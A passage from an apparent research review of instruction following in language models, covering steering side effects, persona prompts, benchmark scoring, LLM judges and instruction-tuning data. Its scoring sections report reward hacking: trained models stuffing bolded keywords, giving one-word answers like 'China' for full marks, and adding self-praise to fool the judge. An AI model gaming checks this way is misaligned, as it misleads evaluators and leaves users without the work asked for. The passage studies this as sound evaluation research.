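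Some side effects follow patterns in ordinary writing. Texts that are hard to read also tend to be formal, and when Llama 3.3 70B was asked to make a text harder to read, it usually made the text more formal too. Its error was 0.404 when the request changed both attributes in the same direction and 0.535 when it changed them in opposite directions. Some of these side effects may not matter, since a user who asks for harder text may also expect more formality, but they clearly matter when the user has asked for less formality.

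### Attempts to reduce side effects

If the first view is right, a better prompt should fix this. Chang and colleagues tried specific advice on how to make each change, a request to plan the edits first, and an order to change nothing else even if the result sounded unnatural. Specific advice without the order to change nothing else lowered Llama 3.1 8B's miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but no prompt made the side-effect share low. They didn't run an optimiser such as GEPA, which could have used the attribute scores as feedback.

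Sampling several responses and keeping the one with the lowest steering error helped more. With four attempts per request, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404, lower than any model reached with one attempt. The model can evidently write texts closer to the request but rarely does. Doubling the number of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031, so further gains soon require many more attempts. The method also needs a program that can score each attempt against the exact target, which a developer won't have for qualities like warmth.

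Chang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, rewarding low steering error. The test was simpler, with requests to change one of only two attributes, reading difficulty and formality. The figures are averages, so they aren't comparable with the medians above.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side-effect share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
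| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training cut the steering error by more than half, while the side-effect share rose slightly. The side-effect comparison is a little unfair to the trained model because, before training, the model returned the text unchanged for 13.2% of requests, and unchanged text has no side effects. After training, it no longer did this.

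The last two rows show why the model has to be rewarded both for changing formality by the right amount and for avoiding side effects, such as a change in reading difficulty. Rewarding only one gives the model no incentive to do the other.

The trained model was also tested on requests to change both attributes at once, which it had not been trained on. Before training, side effects were worse when the two changes went in opposite directions (0.330) than when they went in the same direction (0.216). After training, the figures were 0.317 for opposite directions and 0.322 for the same direction. The gap shrank mostly because side effects got worse for same-direction changes, though Chang and colleagues take the smaller gap as a sign that the model controls the two attributes more independently.

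One rewrite shows how the trained model could satisfy the scoring program without writing well. Asked to make a news story less formal, it changed "thrust into the limelight" to "totally getting roasted" and added so many filler phrases that the average sentence grew from 23 to 33 words. The reading formula, which uses words per sentence and syllables per word, rated the result almost three school grades harder, though many readers might find it no harder than the original. When a language model judged which of two versions scored higher on an attribute, it agreed with the programs between 67% and 84% of the time, so the programs do measure these attributes, but only roughly.

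The newest models in the study, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, date from spring 2025, and nobody seems to have published results for later models on the same test. Current models may well be better at it.

### Side effects of persona prompts

Developers create the simulated users discussed earlier with persona prompts, which tell a model what kind of person to be. To test whether an assistant serves cautious and adventurous customers equally well, a developer might change one line of the persona and keep the rest. The comparison is fair only if nothing else about the simulated customer changes.

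Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, tested this by switching a persona's attitude to risk and asking about something unrelated, such as whether the person would choose a phone case in vivid tangerine or muted pewter. When the prompt didn't mention colour, all 13 models changed some of these choices. The prompt left colour open, so these changes aren't failures to follow instructions.

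They then added a statement about colour and tested five open-weight models with 24 to 32 billion parameters on 477 invented scenarios. The scenarios covered attitudes to risk and colour, and to time and sound. They counted a scenario as affected if switching the first trait moved the probability of the unrelated choice by more than 15 percentage points. When the prompt said the person strongly preferred one option, at most 3.6% of scenarios were affected. When it said the person had no preference, 37.7% to 76.3% were affected, depending on the model.

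A person with no colour preference could still pick pewter 80% of the time, as long as that figure stays about the same whether or not they like risk. Ren and colleagues didn't use rewording as a baseline, but general sensitivity to wording is unlikely to explain the result, because when a choice shifted both with and without the statement of no preference, it shifted in the same direction in 1,237 of 1,240 cases.

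In another test, simulated investors chose between a volatile fund and a stable one. The prompt said that they had no colour preference and that the brochure colours were random. When the volatile fund had the vivid brochure, switching the persona from cautious to adventurous raised the probability of choosing that fund by 95.0 percentage points on average. When the colours were swapped, the increase was 69.5 points. The irrelevant brochure colour therefore changed the estimated effect of risk preference by 25.5 points. This difference came from three of the five models, and the other two showed little or none.

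For two of the three models, the output correctly stated at least 97% of the time that the person had no colour preference, yet the colour still affected the choice. Misreading the prompt therefore does not fully explain the problem, and asking a model to describe the persona would not reveal it.

Ren and colleagues traced most of the effect to the step where the model compares the options and refers back to the description of the person's attitude to risk. Blocking that step reduced the unwanted shifts by 72% to 88%. But the model needs the same step to make choices that do involve risk, so fully blocking it also removed almost all of the intended effect.

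This case is harder to explain under the first view than the travel assistant that left out visas, because the requirement was already in the prompt and the model could repeat it. Similarly, Llama 3.1 8B changed other parts of a text after being told to change nothing else. In both studies, models were better at making a requested change than at keeping everything else the same.

Longer prompts didn't solve the problem either. Ren and colleagues tried rules about which choices the trait should affect, explicit prohibitions and detailed life stories. With the life stories, the trait still affected 40.5% to 71.1% of scenarios. Giving the person a definite preference works, but then the developer is no longer simulating someone who has no preference. It can also weaken the effect of the trait under study. Qwen3-32B kept only 82% of its response to that trait when the prompt gave the person one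 of the two possible preferences.

For now, a developer who compares simulated users is better off removing incidental details such as colours from the scenario. If that isn't possible, running each scenario with the details swapped will at least show how much they affect the result.

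## How compliance and quality are scored

Evaluators score outputs for compliance (whether they meet the stated constraints), quality, or both, because an instruction can change an output without making it good enough to use. They mainly use programs, rubrics, comparisons between two responses, and trained human raters. Some still use the older method of counting the words an output shares with a reference answer.

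### Why word overlap misleads

Rouge-L, the measure behind most of Kung and Peng's results, is based on the longest shared series of words, which may have gaps. If that series has L words and the texts have m and n words, the score is

$$\text{Rouge-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Suppose a customer asks about a refund, and the reference answer is "Yes, you can get a full refund within seven days." The incorrect reply "No, you can't get a full refund within seven days" shares eight words with the reference and gets a word-overlap F1 score of 0.80. The correct reply "Of course. We'll return all your money if you ask within a week" shares only "you," "within" and "a," and scores 0.26. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts shared sequences of up to four words. Without adjustments, it would give the correct reply zero because no two consecutive words match.

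Overlap measures are more useful when a good answer can take only a few forms, as with a name or a date. Adding reference answers helps a little in dialogue, but nobody can write down every acceptable reply.

### Constraints that a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced IFEval, which has 541 prompts with one to three constraints each, drawn from 25 types. One prompt is a request for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well. The checker stores the relation "at least" and the number 400, counts the words in the response, and returns a pass or a fail. It takes very little compute and always returns the same result for the same response.

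IFEval has a strict and a loose version of each check. The loose version also accepts a response that would pass if its first line, last line or some of its formatting were removed. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of a response with the line "Sure, here is the answer:" before correct JSON (a data format), which fails the strict check but passes the loose one. A person would hardly notice the extra line, but software that reads the JSON might crash, so the right version depends on whether a person or software will read the output.

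Most of a high IFEval score depends on the instruction. In *DIAL* (2026), five models passed 62% to 83% of the prompts, but only about 10% when the constraints were left out.

A program checks only what it was written to check, so a 400-word post about football would pass the test above. No short program can determine whether a condolence letter is kind.

### Task-level and constraint-level pass rates

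When tasks have several constraints, there are two ways to add up the results. Let v_ij be 1 if the response to task i meets its j-th constraint and 0 if it doesn't. With N tasks and m_i constraints in task i,

$$\text{task-level pass rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{m_i} v_{ij}, \qquad \text{constraint-level pass rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} v_{ij}}{\sum_i m_i}$$

The product is 1 only if the response meets every constraint. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks with three constraints each and misses one constraint in every task. It meets 20 of 30 constraints, so its constraint-level pass rate is 67%, but its task-level pass rate is 0%. If the ten misses all fell in four tasks, the constraint-level rate would still be 67%, but the task-level rate would be 60%.

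The task-level rate is closer to what a user cares about, which is how often a response needs no correction. It tends to fall as tasks get more constraints, so it isn't comparable between tests with different numbers of constraints per task. The constraint-level rate is better for finding which requirements models often fail to meet.

IFEval's names for the two are prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy, but *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "prompt-level" for the average share of constraints that each response meets. That average can be high even if no response meets all its constraints.

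### Why IFEval no longer separates the strongest models

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the four best models scored between 94.1% and 95.9% on IFEval, with GPT-5 at the top of that range. With 541 prompts, the margin of error at that level is about 1.7 points either way, so the test can't reliably rank the four. Dong and colleagues also had to correct some of the original prompts, which were flawed or ambiguous.

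High IFEval scores may also reflect practice on the test's own types of constraint. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) note that the developers of Nemotron-4 340B generated training data from IFEval's list of constraints. To test whether the skill carries over to new constraints, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues built IFBench, a test with 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, such as using two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench, while many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval.

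Part of that gap is due to difficulty rather than overfitting, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose hard constraints. Their training experiments are better evidence of overfitting. Using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, they trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 on IFEval's 25 constraint types and 29 others, none of which are in IFBench. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%, so some of the skill carried over. But when they varied how many of IFEval's types were in the training data, IFEval scores changed much more than IFBench scores did.

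Performance even depended on the numbers in the constraints. Models trained on limits of, say, 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models whose training had covered that range. A developer who trains on verifiable constraints should therefore hold out some constraint types for testing.

Dong and colleagues extended IFEval into IFEval++, which adds nine variants of each original prompt. Three are reworded, three have an extra constraint that doesn't conflict with the others, and three have a changed number or task. A model gets credit only if it passes every prompt in the group.

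| Prompts GPT-5 had to pass | Groups passed (%) |
|---|---|
| The original | 95.9 |
| The original and three rewordings | 90.4 |
| The original and three with a changed number or task | 88.7 |
| The original and three with an extra constraint | 86.5 |
| All ten | 78.4 |

Much of the fall to 78.4% comes from the stricter rule, not from small changes confusing the model. A model that failed 4.1% of prompts at random would pass all ten prompts in a group only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better because its failures tended to occur in the same groups.

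Among the variants, rewording the prompt reduced compliance least, while adding a requirement or slightly changing a number reduced it more. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-8B, raising a limit from 600 to 610 words made many responses fail. The ranking also changed when models had to pass all ten prompts, with Gemma 3 27B moving from 17th of 26 open-weight models on IFEval to seventh.

### Rubrics graded by a model

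A rubric can cover requirements that are too vague for a program to check. For InFoBench, Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) split 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no questions. One instruction is to write ten one-sentence hotel reviews, half positive and half negative, each with a numbered heading, and then a two-sentence summary. One of its eight questions is whether every review is one sentence long, so a single longer review makes the answer "no".

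Splitting an instruction into yes/no questions makes grading more consistent. Three experts assessed five models' responses to 50 instructions, first with an overall score from 1 to 5 and then with the questions. Qin and colleagues used the results to decide which of two models had done better on each instruction. The experts' agreement on the better model, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.28 with overall scores and 0.53 with the questions.

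InFoBench reports the share of individual requirements a model meets, which can be higher than the share of instructions it follows in full. GPT-4 met 89.1% of the requirements in the harder half of the test, where instructions averaged 6.3 requirements each. If its misses were independent, it would have fully met only about 48% of those instructions.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the task-level rate instead. Experts wrote all 1,645 prompts, which include long conversations and system prompts, and the rubrics for grading them. In one example, a user asks for five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, ordered by walking time, with the trail names bolded, italicized and underlined. The response met six of the seven criteria (86%) but failed the task because its headings were only bold. The best model tested, GPT-5, passed 77.9% of tasks. This probably understates how well it handles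 ordinary requests, because the experts kept only prompts on which a model had already failed.

The choice between the two rates also matters when the rubric is used as a training reward. He et al. trained Llama 4 Maverick with reinforcement learning. Its average task-level rate rose from 51.4% to 58.1% when only responses that met every criterion earned a reward, and to 53.6% when the reward was the share of criteria met.

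A rubric can miss a serious fault that its author didn't think of or left out on purpose. AdvancedIF avoids testing factual accuracy, and none of the seven questions about the hikes covers whether the walking times are right. Vague questions are a problem too. Qin and colleagues point out that people disagree about whether a questionnaire is "helpful".

### Pairwise preference and human raters

In a pairwise comparison, a person or an LLM judge sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one. A rater can choose the warmer of two condolence letters, for example, without defining warmth. This makes the method useful for judging tone, and for the studies of literary style described earlier.

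A preference doesn't show why one response won, or whether either was acceptable. A judge might prefer the warmer of two letters even if it is twice the permitted length. Raghavendra and colleagues' judge usually preferred the model that was much worse at mathematics. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from one pair for two models to 45 pairs for ten.

Trained human raters can apply a rubric, compare responses or give an overall score, and they can notice a problem that nobody listed in advance. They are expensive, though. Qin and colleagues compared three sources of answers to the yes/no questions for the 50 instructions:

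| Rater | Cost | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts | $1,416 | 24 hours | 100% (by definition) |
| Crowd workers | $187.50 | 36 hours | 84% |
| GPT-4 | $19.40 | 1 hour | 89% |

Accuracy here means agreement with the experts' majority vote, so the experts' own score doesn't show that they were right. They weren't specialists in every subject and sometimes had to look things up. The prices and the model are also old. Still, if GPT-4 already agreed with the experts more than crowd workers did, paying untrained people to fill in rubrics is hard to justify.

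Untrained readers are still worth asking if they are the intended audience, because general readers and trained writers disagreed about AI prose in the experiments on literary imitation.

### Meeting the constraints without doing the task

A model trained to satisfy a checker can learn to satisfy it while neglecting the request. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a user asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and the prompt also requires at least 972 words, several keywords and some highlighted text. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and didn't solve the problem.

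Response quality also fell on AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM judge compares a model's responses with those of a reference model. Tülu's score dropped from 33.5 to 21.3 as its IFEval score rose to 92.2%. Pyatkin and colleagues then added a reward model that scored the whole response. Responses that met the constraints received a bonus if the reward model rated them highly and a penalty if it didn't. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score reached only 30%, compared with 44.6% without the reward model.

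Purpura and colleagues think evaluators should measure compliance separately from success at the task, so that weakness in one doesn't hide how well the model does on the other. That is sensible for diagnosis as long as the evaluator measures both, since the flower shop answer would get full marks if only compliance were scored.

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, October 2026) introduced LIFT-Bench, which combines the two. It has 784 tasks, most of which ask for a document that follows a given outline, with different constraints for each section. In a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, for example, the history section must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times, and cover the competition's origins and its importance to the sport. Programs check the language and the word count, and an LLM judge checks the content.

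For tasks with an outline, the score is

$$\text{score} = 0.1 \times (\text{share of structure checks passed}) + 0.9 \times (\text{share of all other constraints met})$$

Goldstein and colleagues expect a response with no real content to score close to zero. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because format and content constraints both count toward the same 90% of the score. A document that followed the outline and met its two format constraints but neither of its two content constraints would score 0.55. The score is also an average, so GPT-5.5's 0.96 on tasks with outlines doesn't mean it completed 96% of them. It scored 0.71 on tasks without an outline, where every constraint applied to the whole response.

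Goldstein and colleagues made LIFT-Train, a training set that uses the same scoring. They compared it with Pyatkin and colleagues' IFTrain, whose rewards depend only on program checks. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on each set for 180 steps of GRPO.

| Test (score out of 100) | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
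| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each training set mainly improved scores on the test it resembles. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, a benchmark of human-written instructions, resemble neither training set as closely, and the score differences on them are too small to support firm conclusions.

The responses themselves are more convincing evidence. During training on IFTrain, the median answer to held-out prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and to 18 when training continued to step 390. By then, 38% of the answers scored at least 0.8 with fewer than 30 words. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of the Chinese revolution of 1911, with no word used more than four times, the model answered "China" and got full marks. With LIFT-Train, no answer with fewer than 30 words scored at least 0.8.

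The two sets also differ in subject and format, and a task that requires a long document discourages one-word answers anyway. Goldstein and colleagues partly addressed this by training on a version of LIFT-Train without outlines, and the answers didn't collapse there either. *VerIF* (2025) also found that combining the two kinds of check helped. Removing the LLM judge from its training reward lowered the score on CFBench, a test with broader checklists, from 72% to 59%.

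### How far to trust an LLM judge

LLM judges have preferences that have nothing to do with the instruction. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which judges favoured the first of two responses and the longer one, and sometimes their own output. The size of these biases in older models is a poor guide to current ones, but a developer can measure them directly:

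- **Order:** show each pair both ways round, and count a win only if the judge picks the same response both times.
- **Length:** check whether a model still wins when the two responses are about equally long.
- **Own output:** repeat the grading with a judge from another company.

Yes/no rubrics avoid the order problem because the judge sees one response at a time, but some judges are still stricter than others. Xu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B grade the same responses from 14 models, and found that changing the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points. Twelve of the models got their highest score from Claude, and 13 got their lowest from GPT-5.5. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so any bias a judge had toward its own output was too small to affect the ranking much.

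Any two of these judges agreed on 94% to 96% of rubric items, which is less impressive than it sounds. Most items pass, so two judges would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If two judges each pass 93% of items, they would agree by chance 87% of the time, so an observed agreement of 95% gives a kappa of only 0.62. Xu and colleagues measured kappas between 0.53 and 0.64. A judge's verdict on a single item is therefore unreliable, even when averages over thousands of items are stable.

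Agreement between judges also can't reveal a mistake they share, so the judge has to be compared with people. Goldstein and colleagues had people label 305 responses, each for one constraint, and they accepted 227 and rejected 78. When the judge, Gemma 4 31B, read the whole document, it passed 68 of the 78 that people had rejected. Showing it only the part that the constraint applied to was an easy improvement, but it still passed 45 of the 78, more than half. With this shorter text, it wrongly rejected only six of the 227 that people had accepted.

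With labels like these, a developer can estimate the true pass rate π from the rate q that the judge reports. If the judge passes a share a of good responses and a share b of bad ones, then

$$q = a\pi + b(1-\pi), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{q-b}{a-b}$$

For Gemma, a is 221/227, or 0.974, and b is 45/78, or 0.577. A reported pass rate of 90% would then mean a true rate of about 81%. Because b is estimated from only 78 responses, the true rate could plausibly be from 74% to 85%. Goldstein and colleagues chose the sample partly using an earlier judge's verdicts, so these error rates may also not be typical of the whole test.

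A reasonable way to calibrate a judge is as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred responses from the models under test, including plenty that are likely to fail.
2. Have at least two trained people answer each rubric question without seeing the judge's verdict. If they often disagree, rewrite the question.
3. Run the judge on the same questions, and count its false passes and false failures separately.
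4. Try a stronger judge or give it only the relevant passage, then measure the error rates again on responses that played no part in the choice.
5. Correct the reported scores with the formula above, and give a range.

If the judge is still too lenient, a developer can train it on the human labels. He et al. trained Llama 4 Maverick this way, which raised its F1 score, a measure of agreement with experts that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.515 to 0.728. But o3-mini, a reasoning model they prompted without training, scored 0.723, so choosing a better judge may work as well as training one.

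A judge's calibration can also become outdated, especially if its scores are used as a training reward. He et al. found that models learned to add remarks such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!", which misled the judge. They added one criterion to penalise such remarks and another to penalise unfinished answers. Both faults may be rare in responses written before that training, so a developer who trains against a judge needs to recalibrate it with new human labels afterwards.

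## Does it matter whether people or models write the training instructions?

The evidence suggests that it makes some difference whether people or a language model write the requests used for instruction tuning, but the quality of the responses probably matters more. Instruction tuning needs many requests and responses, and people or a model can write either. This makes it easy to mistake the effect of who wrote the responses for the effect of who wrote the requests.

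Much of this evidence dates from 2022 and 2023 and involves models far less capable than current ones. It is still useful because later datasets build on the same methods, and because some of the evaluations were misleading in ways that are still common.

### Instructions written by people

FLAN's instructions were short templates. For *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected fuller ones from 88 contributors, covering 1,616 tasks. Each task has a definition, averaging 57 words, and usually a few examples of right and wrong outputs. They trained the 11-billion-parameter T5 on part of the collection and tested it on 119 English tasks from categories left out of training. With a definition and two solved examples in the prompt, the tuned model scored 62.0 on Rouge-L, compared with 52.1 for InstructGPT and 30.2 for T5 before tuning. Copying the output of one of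 the examples scored 28.5.

To measure what the definitions contributed, the team trained 3-billion-parameter models on different parts of the instructions. When the test prompt contained only a definition, a model trained with definitions scored 45.0, almost 12 points higher than the 33.3 scored by one trained with just a short task label. The definition mattered less when the prompt also had two examples. The scores were then 54.3 with the definition and 49.3 without it. This fits the results of Kung and Peng, who used the same collection and found that models could work out much of a task from examples.

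Adding more kinds of task kept improving the results, but adding more than 64 examples per task did not. However, most of the outputs in the collection are short, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models write essays or letters.

Gupta and colleagues did the same for conversation. InstructDial puts 59 dialogue datasets into instruction form as 48 tasks, with three to ten hand-written definitions and prompts for each. They started from BART0, a 406-million-parameter model already tuned on general tasks, and tested it on six dialogue tasks left out of the new training. They also trained a version without instructions, giving it only the task's name, any answer options and any required content.

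| Unseen task | Measure | BART0 | Trained without instructions | Trained with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most relevant of four replies | Accuracy (%) | 22.2 | 23.0 | 66.7 |
| Choose the answer to a question about a conversation | Accuracy (%) | 58.5 | 43.2 | 59.5 |
| Identify how two people are related | Accuracy (%) | 6.3 | 15.1 | 17.8 |
| Decide whether evidence supports a reply | Accuracy (%) | 33.7 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
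| Write a reply that begins with a given phrase | Replies that did (%) | 4.2 | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| The same | Rouge-L | 12.0 | 27.0 | 26.4 |
| Write a reply using background knowledge | Rouge-L | 13.3 | 20.8 | 21.4 |

On the first task, the version trained without instructions did no better than guessing, so the instructions clearly helped the model choose a reply, but they made little difference when it had to write one. Most of the improvement in generation came from training on dialogue, and the model needed little more than a task name and the required phrase. Gupta and colleagues write that the version without instructions was worse on every task, but its Rouge-L score on the phrase task was slightly higher.

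The wording of an instruction often mattered more than whether it appeared in training. Across the hand-written versions, the share of the model's replies that began with the required phrase ranged from 49.8% to 62.3%, and its accuracy in choosing answers ranged from 52.5% to 75.0%.

Gupta and colleagues added training tasks about the instructions themselves, such as picking the one that matches a given input and output, to make the model attend to instructions. Without these tasks, accuracy at choosing replies fell from 66.7% to 44.5%, while Rouge-L scores for writing rose slightly. Rouge-L may be the wrong measure for the writing tasks, though. On replies using background knowledge, GPT-3 scored only 11.6 on Rouge-L but 83.8 on an automatic measure of coherence, where the instruction-tuned model scored 68.5.

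### Self-Instruct

Collections like these take a lot of work and mostly contain tasks that interest researchers. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had GPT-3, a base model, write its own training data:

1. People write 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one solved example, to start the pool.
2. GPT-3 reads eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two from its own earlier output, and writes new ones.
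3. GPT-3 writes inputs and outputs for each new instruction. For classification tasks it chooses the label first, because otherwise its inputs tend to fit the same label.
4. A program discards any instruction whose Rouge-L similarity to one already in the pool is 0.7 or higher. It also removes duplicates and tasks that need images.
5. The remaining tasks join the pool, and the loop repeats. The team then trains GPT-3 on the result.

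This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 solved examples. In a sample of 200, one of the authors found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct.

On the 119 test tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, the training raised GPT-3's Rouge-L score from 6.8 to 39.9. The starting score is misleadingly low because GPT-3 received only the task definition and often kept writing when it should have stopped. With two solved examples in the prompt, it had scored 45.0 in the earlier study. A longer prompt could therefore provide much of the 33-point gain.

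Wang, Kordi and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about 50,000 human-made examples from Super-NaturalInstructions. That model scored 49.5, compared with 39.9 for Self-Instruct. But on 252 new requests for things like emails and social media posts, the people who wrote the requests rated the Self-Instruct model's responses far above those of the models trained on human-made research tasks.

Training on each dataset worked best for the test it resembled, so the comparison can't separate the effect of who wrote the instructions from the effect of what they were about. The responses mattered too. When the team kept the model-written instructions but had a later version of InstructGPT rewrite the responses, the trained model did 10% better with the graders.

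*Instructive Dialogue Summarization with Query Aggregations* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2023) used a similar method to teach a model to summarise conversations according to a user's question. A model wrote five questions for each existing summary, and filters then removed those that seemed unanswerable or repetitive. In a check of 100 items, 75% had both a new question and a correct answer with filtering, compared with 45% without it.

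Their tests also show how easily a detail of the prompt can distort a comparison based on word overlap. ChatGPT's overlap score (Rouge-1) rose from 32.7 to 40.8 when the instruction stated the length of the reference summary, so part of its apparent weakness was that it wrote longer summaries than the references.

### Imitating a stronger model

Later developers often took responses from a stronger model instead of the one they were training. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Alpaca, whose training data came from GPT-3.5, and notes that a growing share of instruction data is synthetic.

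In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA models on ChatGPT's responses, mostly to requests that people had written and shared online. Crowd workers then compared the models' responses to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which were which. They judged about 70% of the best imitation model's responses to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

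On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31. More imitation data did little to improve scores on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, and sometimes lowered them. Using a larger base model did improve these scores.

The raters missed this because the models had learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before training and 81% after. GPT-4 judged 57% of LLaMA's answers to have an authoritative tone before training and 98% after. One answer about two machine learning algorithms had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but it was completely wrong. A rater without expertise could easily prefer such an answer.

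The choice of prompts may also have helped hide the weakness. Gudibande and colleagues left out coding prompts because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably, but those prompts might have exposed the gap in ability. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern as the crowd workers', so using it as the judge didn't solve the problem.

Natural Questions could also mislead in the opposite direction, because it counts only exact matches. A model that has learned to chat may lose marks for giving a correct answer in a full sentence. Training the 13-billion-parameter model on 6,000 short question-answer pairs from ChatGPT raised its score to 27, but some of that gain may come from practice at giving short answers rather than from new knowledge.

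Imitation also did more than please raters. *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction* (2025) reports that training Llama 3 8B on 112,000 shared ChatGPT conversations raised the share of IFEval prompts it passed from 16.3% to 38.5%. A confident tone can't raise that score, so imitation evidently taught the model to follow some instructions without giving it much of the knowledge it lacked.

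### An instruction for each turn

In a long conversation, a fixed instruction such as "write the next reply" doesn't specify what each reply should do. In *Context-dependent Instruction Tuning for Dialogue Response Generation*, Kwak, Kim and Hwang (2023) trained a single model to write an instruction for the current turn and then follow it, whereas the system described earlier uses one model to instruct another.

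They first trained a model on Self-Instruct's data to predict an instruction from its input and output, and used it to add an instruction to every turn in two collections of conversations, DailyDialog and PersonaChat. They then trained FLAN-T5 small, with 77 million parameters, on a mixture of four tasks. In two of them, it had to predict either the instruction or the reply from the conversation so far. In the other two, it was also given the reply when predicting the instruction, or the instruction when predicting the reply.

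On DailyDialog, the BLEU score for single words was 0.455 for a model trained without instructions, 0.457 with a few fixed instructions, and 0.470 with an instruction for each turn. The replies also became more varied, with the share of distinct word pairs rising from 0.205 to 0.256. On PersonaChat, the model scored 0.496, slightly above the 0.482 of a specialised dialogue model five times its size, but the larger model still scored higher on DailyDialog (0.481).

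The gain is small, and the design can't show that the instructions caused it. The model with an instruction for each turn was also trained to predict instructions, unlike the models it was compared with. That training alone could have helped it learn more about conversation. Kwak and colleagues could have separated this effect from that of the instructions themselves by removing or swapping the instructions given to the fully trained model.

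The reported upper bound of 0.561 comes from instructions written by a model that had seen the real reply. Those instructions can reveal part of the reply, so the figure doesn't show how much a better instruction could achieve in practice.

### Recent comparisons at equal size

The cleanest recent comparison is by Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They took the first message from about 450,000 real chatbot conversations and had current open-weight models write new responses. They compared the result with Magpie, a family of datasets in which a tuned model writes the request after receiving only the opening of an empty user message.

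They trained Llama 3.1 8B on equal numbers of pairs from each source. The scores below are from MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations from 1 to 10.

| Training pairs | Model that wrote the responses | Model-written requests | Human-written requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49,052 | Llama 3.1 405B for both | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| 200,000 | Gemma 2 27B for both | 5.82 | 6.50 |
| 300,000 | Llama 3.1 70B for model-written, 405B for human-written | 6.40 | 6.54 |

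In the first two rows, the same model wrote both sets of responses, so a judge's bias toward one model's style shouldn't favour either side much. Models trained on human requests scored 0.6 to 0.7 points higher. Ma and colleagues attribute the whole difference to the instructions, but selection may explain part of it. For the first row, they matched the size of the smaller dataset by keeping the 49,052 pairs with the highest-rated responses, about 11% of their collection. The second row is a fairer test because they kept 44% of their pairs, and the Magpie set had been filtered too.

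Which model wrote the responses mattered much more than who wrote the instructions. The same model scored 4.15 when trained on human requests with the original chatbot responses from 2023, even with the best response chosen where several were available. It scored 6.82 when trained on those requests with new responses from Llama 3.1 405B.

This may explain why another study seems to favour model-written requests. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HSS-Synth*, trained the base version of Qwen3 8B on various datasets, using at most 230,000 pairs from each. On writing tests, the model scored 32.0 before training, 32.4 after training on WildChat's human requests, and 42.6 after training on Magpie's model-written ones. But WildChat's responses came from early versions of ChatGPT, while several models wrote Magpie's, so the result doesn't show that the human requests were worse.

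Peng and colleagues' own dataset provides a more direct test of the responses. A model wrote requests that could have produced existing web documents, then answered them. Letting it consult the document while answering raised the average score of the model trained on this data from 38.7 to 47.7 on instruction-following tests, but only from 58.9 to 60.0 on writing tests.

### Training on whole conversations

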